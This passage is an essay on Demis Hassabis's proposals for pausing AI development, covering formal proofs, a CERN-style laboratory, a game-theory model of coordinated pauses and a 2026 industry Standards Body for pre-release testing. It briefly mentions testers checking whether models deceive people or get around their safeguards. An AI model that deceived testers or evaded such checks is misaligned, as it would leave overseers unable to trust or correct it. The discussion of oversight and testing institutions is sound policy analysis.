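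The Riemann proof has a similar limit. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reviewers still had to confirm that the code proved the right statement, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains. They could do so because Lean's mathematics library already contained a vetted version of the hypothesis, but there is no vetted statement of "this model is safe" to compare a proof with. Even for Valiant's conjecture, Anthropic's paper notes that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal claims. The Riemann proof also doesn't show that Claude is honest, because the theorem is about prime numbers and would be true even if Claude had lied to Alpöge about everything else.

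Since 2022, AI has made one half of Hassabis's idea easier, because machines can now find and check very long proofs. But people still have to work out what to prove. Until they do, a lab has to rely on arguments from tests and safeguards, such as Google's safety cases. These arguments can miss behaviour nobody thought to test for.

### What Tao and other scientists did

Tao, whom Hassabis had tried to interest in this work, has since become one of the best-known advocates of AI in mathematics. In November 2025 Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues published a paper on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the model tries to improve on the best. They tried it on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight, according to Quanta Magazine's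 *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have matched any single result with a few months' work. Encouraging the language model also seemed to help, though the team did not know why.

The paper did map some of a system's limits, which is part of what Hassabis wanted, but it did so by testing the system on mathematical problems. Tao's interest in automatic proof-checking is closer to Hassabis's idea. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how a checker lets many people solve small pieces of a problem and combine them without having to trust one another. A large group of scientists analysing an AI system would need something similar. However, Tao has applied the method to mathematics, and his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians was also about mathematics. McBurnett's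 *After the heroes* (2026) reports that he argued there that mathematicians should care less about being first to a proof and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results.

Other scientists did come to the AI companies, though mostly to use the systems in their own fields. Alpöge is on Anthropic's staff. 新智元 describes Pagano as a visiting researcher at DeepMind, and VentureBeat describes Nathaniel Craig, a physicist who worked with Astra on a problem in particle physics, as a visiting scientist at OpenAI. Their results are impressive and show the public what the models can do, but they don't rule out any behavior by the models.

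This makes another objection under WilliamKiely's post look stronger than it did in 2022. A reader asked why the work should wait for the gray zone if it was so pressing. Hassabis might have answered that scientists can't analyse a system before it exists, and that results about the models of 2022 might not apply to those built just before AGI. That is a reason to save the final checks for later, but a poor one for delaying the search for methods, which takes years, or the attempt to define "safe" precisely, which doesn't require a finished system. Scientists could have begun both in 2022 without any lab having to pause.

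## The CERN model and the bodies proposed in its place

A pause that covers every leading lab needs an organiser, and Hassabis did not name one in 2022. He has since described two kinds. His ideal is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, which nobody has built. In July 2026 he also proposed a US-led testing body funded by the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a version of that body, but without the government oversight he asked for.

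### What copying CERN would mean

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly because none could easily afford a leading physics laboratory alone. About two dozen states now pay for it, roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Separate teams there also check each other's results, as when two teams using different detectors on the same collider found the Higgs boson in 2012.

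A CERN for AI could build AGI itself. Governments would pool their money, chips and researchers, and companies would leave the last stage of development to the joint laboratory. This would end the race only if everyone else stopped, since otherwise the laboratory would be one more competitor. Alternatively, the laboratory could do only safety research while companies kept building the models. It could then start work before anyone agreed to stop, but it would need the companies to give its researchers access, and it could not slow them down.

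Some of CERN's features, such as open publication, would be hard to copy. Physicists can publish everything because findings like the mass of the Higgs boson can do little harm. A laboratory that published working instructions for building AGI would give them to everyone, including the people the project was meant to keep them from. Safety results are easier to share, which is a point in favour of the more modest version.

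Money is also a problem for the CERN model, because European governments had to pool their physics budgets but the leading AI companies can already pay for their own machines. CERN spends well under two billion Swiss francs a year, while Alphabet alone put about $90 billion into data centres and other capital projects in 2025.

### How Hassabis has used the comparison

Hassabis was using the CERN comparison by October 2023, nineteen months after the Fry interview. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told the Guardian that governments should start with something like the UN's climate panel, which reviews research for them. The CERN he had in mind then was a laboratory for AI safety, which would come after the panel and perhaps be followed one day by an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear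 material to weapons.

By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Hassabis's CERN model had moved closer to building AGI, as an international research collaboration at the frontier of its development. He paired it with an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and with a supervising body, a sort of technical United Nations, through which many countries would help decide how the systems were used. The inspectors are essential because the joint project's caution would achieve little if a careless project could overtake it undetected. The supervising body addresses a question he had raised with Fry about who decides which goals an AI should have.

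Hassabis was not hopeful about achieving any of this. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He cited climate policy as a bad sign. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

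At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. In the same answer, parts of which are quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), he said "I sometimes talk about setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI". He wanted a "rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI", so this CERN would at least take part in building it. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on minimum standards, and that cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

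He expressed similar views that spring. At an event reported by Fortune (2026), he apparently called for more international coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today". He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that the CERN approach was the ideal, but that competition had displaced it.

Hassabis's proposal has changed a good deal since the "Avengers" of 2022. He added an institution, then inspectors and a governing body, and expanded the project's work from safety research to the last steps towards AGI. He still proposes bringing the world's best scientists together as AGI gets close.

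### What a conditional promise is worth

The post on New Savanna includes the objection that Hassabis's answer at Davos was easy to give, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. The objection is partly right, because a promise that depends on everyone else commits him to nothing until they are ready. But the other labs can still learn something from it about what he would prefer, and whether that is useful depends on how much the labs trust each other.

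Suppose, for example, that a lab values a pause by everyone at 10 and a race by everyone at 4. Pausing alone is worth 0, because the lab falls behind and the danger remains. Racing while the others pause is worth 7, because the lab gets ahead but loses some of the safety. Let *p* be the chance that all the others pause, and assume for simplicity that otherwise they all race. Pausing is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

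If four other labs each independently keep their word 90% of the time, the probability p that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the lab should pause. If each is only 85% reliable, p falls to about 52% and the lab should race, even though it would have preferred the pause and no lab is lying or reckless. An inspector who raised each lab's reliability by a few percentage points could change the outcome.

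If a lab assigned a payoff of 12 to being the only one racing, it would do better by racing no matter how much it trusted the others. Inspection would then not be enough, and the lab would pause only if somebody could punish it for carrying on. Judging by his answer at Davos, Hassabis would rather pause together, but he can't speak for his competitors.

### Rival states and the problem of checking

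The same difficulty is worse between governments, because no higher authority can punish them. The United States and China each have reason to fear that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. CERN's history offers some encouragement, since it worked with Soviet physicists from the 1960s, during the Cold War. But the precedent is limited, because particle physics gave neither side a military advantage, and CERN still ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

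Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it in hours. However, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could probably count the chips and ask what each large group was being used for. This would work less well over time, as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer chips.

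Hassabis's later plan avoids some of this by starting with one country. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on DeepMind, similarly argues in an interview by Higgins (2026), *We are at a moment of peril with AI*, that regulation is urgent and that Europe will have to follow the American lead. Starting in America is more practical than waiting for a world agreement, but it doesn't meet the condition Hassabis himself set at Davos, where he said that even a pause by the whole West would achieve nothing.

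### The Standards Body of July 2026

Hassabis published his plan as a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which does not mention CERN. He proposes a body that would be American at first and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers, is funded by them and is supervised by a federal agency.

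The proposal was well timed. In June, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials.

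The plan works in stages:

- **Deciding who is covered.** The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker as a Frontier Lab, whatever its country and whether or not it released the model openly. Weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt.
- **Voluntary review.** Frontier Labs would share new models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
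- **A mandatory pass.** Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the US market.
- **Stronger measures.** The body could go further if things became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

Industry would supply most of the money, because the body would need expensive computers and would have to compete with the labs for staff. The labs would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

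The review has two gaps. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model the day before release would still have complied. More importantly, the review comes before release, but a lab can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in November that companies are already using AI to build their next models. A dangerous model could do much of that work before any outside tester saw it.

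Open models are another weak point in Hassabis's plan. He told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous abilities could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. The plan would formally cover such models, but its sanction is exclusion from the US market, which may not matter to a foreign developer who puts a model online for anyone to download.

### How the slowdown clause differs from the 2022 pause

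| | 2022 pause | July 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI enters the gray zone | The situation becomes serious enough |
| Scope | Unclear, perhaps only DeepMind | All Frontier Labs |
| Authority | None named | The Standards Body, under federal oversight |
| Action | Stop raising performance | Slow development |
| Purpose | Study the systems in detail and perhaps prove things about them | Limit serious risks |

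The 2026 version of Hassabis's proposal is much better on scope and authority, the main things missing from his answer to Fry. It could apply to Google's competitors as well as Google, and a named organisation would coordinate it. It is weaker in one respect, because labs that slow down are still making their models stronger.

The trigger has hardly improved, since "if deemed necessary" doesn't specify who would decide or on what evidence. That omission could be serious. In the AI Security Institute's letter, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A board that waited for certainty would probably act too late, and the companies paying for it would have an incentive to ask for certainty.

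Hassabis also no longer ties the slowdown to a research programme. In 2022 the scientists' work was the whole reason for pausing. The essay asks for "time and space" to get the next step right and for "bringing the best minds together", but the experts in its proposed Standards Body would write and run tests. They could find that a lab's model had failed without learning how to build a safer one.

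### What the labs and governments did next

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that rivals praised the essay, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called it "excellent". But they differed on what kind of body they wanted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a model from the first day, while Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, which would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models as leverage.

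Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for shared testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

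The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. As a result, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the three companies now plan to set up the authority themselves by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not publicly settled how it would enforce any of this, and there is no sign that it had opened by 5 December.

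This change matters because FINRA's power to discipline brokers rests on US law, which makes them join a body of this kind, and a broker who is expelled loses the right to do business with the public. A lab could leave a purely private authority if it disliked a ruling. The slowdown clause may be weakened most, since competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and federal supervision would have given them some protection.

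On 22 September, according to Stan, the EU joined 21 countries in asking for international supervision of the most advanced AI. Altman addressed the UN Security Council a day later. He said his company would slow down, and he asked for standards both within countries and between them. People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell whether it has slowed down. The company kept publishing major results in October and November, but it could have obtained them with models it already had. An independent body with access to the labs could check such a claim.

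Britain has since taken up the international side. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, spoke to Hassabis and Amodei on 28 November, and two days later told MPs that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse. These are principles for a future agreement and do not include a pause. *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), from 凤凰网, reports that Hassabis welcomed the statement on 1 December and said it was essential to have human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology.

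No CERN for AGI exists. The European Union has come closest in name. At the Paris summit in 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced public money for very large AI computing centres, a scheme the Commission compared to a CERN for AI. The Commission later started RAISE, a pilot that links European researchers and gives them computing power for science. Both schemes are meant to help Europe keep up, and neither would take over the last steps to AGI from the American and Chinese companies or give those companies a reason to slow down.

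### Who would hold the power

A laboratory that succeeded in carrying out those last steps would be the most powerful institution in the world, and whoever controlled its council or stole its work would have unmatched power. Hassabis's supervising body is meant to deal with this, but countries would still have to agree on how to divide the votes, and it would be hard to persuade the United States or China to accept CERN's rule of one vote per state. The current arrangement is not very reassuring either, since a handful of company executives make most of these decisions.

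At the Fortune event, somebody asked Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a task. Mallaby, who had interviewed him for more than 30 hours and talked to 100 people around him, was "very confident in saying that his values are good". That may well be right, but an arrangement that depends on one person's values can end when that person changes jobs, and Hassabis gave up the daily running of his lab four months after the event.

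A more ordinary worry about the Standards Body is that large companies would write rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this worry, because most start-ups would never be tested. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face tests its established rivals had helped design. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the loss of federal oversight makes that criticism harder to answer than it was in July.

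### Whether bad regulation is worse than none

In October 2026, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that rushing to legislate before people understand a technology almost inevitably produces the wrong rules, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, as 澎湃新闻 reports. A week earlier, he had spoken more mildly of a balance between regulation and opportunity (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026).

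The remark fits the July plan. He was objecting to rules that come too early and can't be changed, and the Standards Body was his way of avoiding them. He wanted its tests to be voluntary at first and become compulsory only after they had been shown to work. The body would revise them perhaps every quarter, which a legislature could not easily do with a statute.

Waiting until lawmakers understand AI well enough to regulate it fits less well with the plan's urgency. Hassabis wrote in the essay that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". If that continues, lawmakers may not understand AI well enough before AGI arrives, or ever. His October forecast leaves only two to three years until AGI. He had also told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, which suggests he didn't think people should wait until they understood more.

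Wrong regulation is not always worse than none. A useless test that delays a harmless model by a month does some harm, but a government can repeal the test, while nobody can undo the release of a dangerous open model. Hassabis's principle is sound where mistakes are easy to correct, but he has argued for years that mistakes with AGI would not be.
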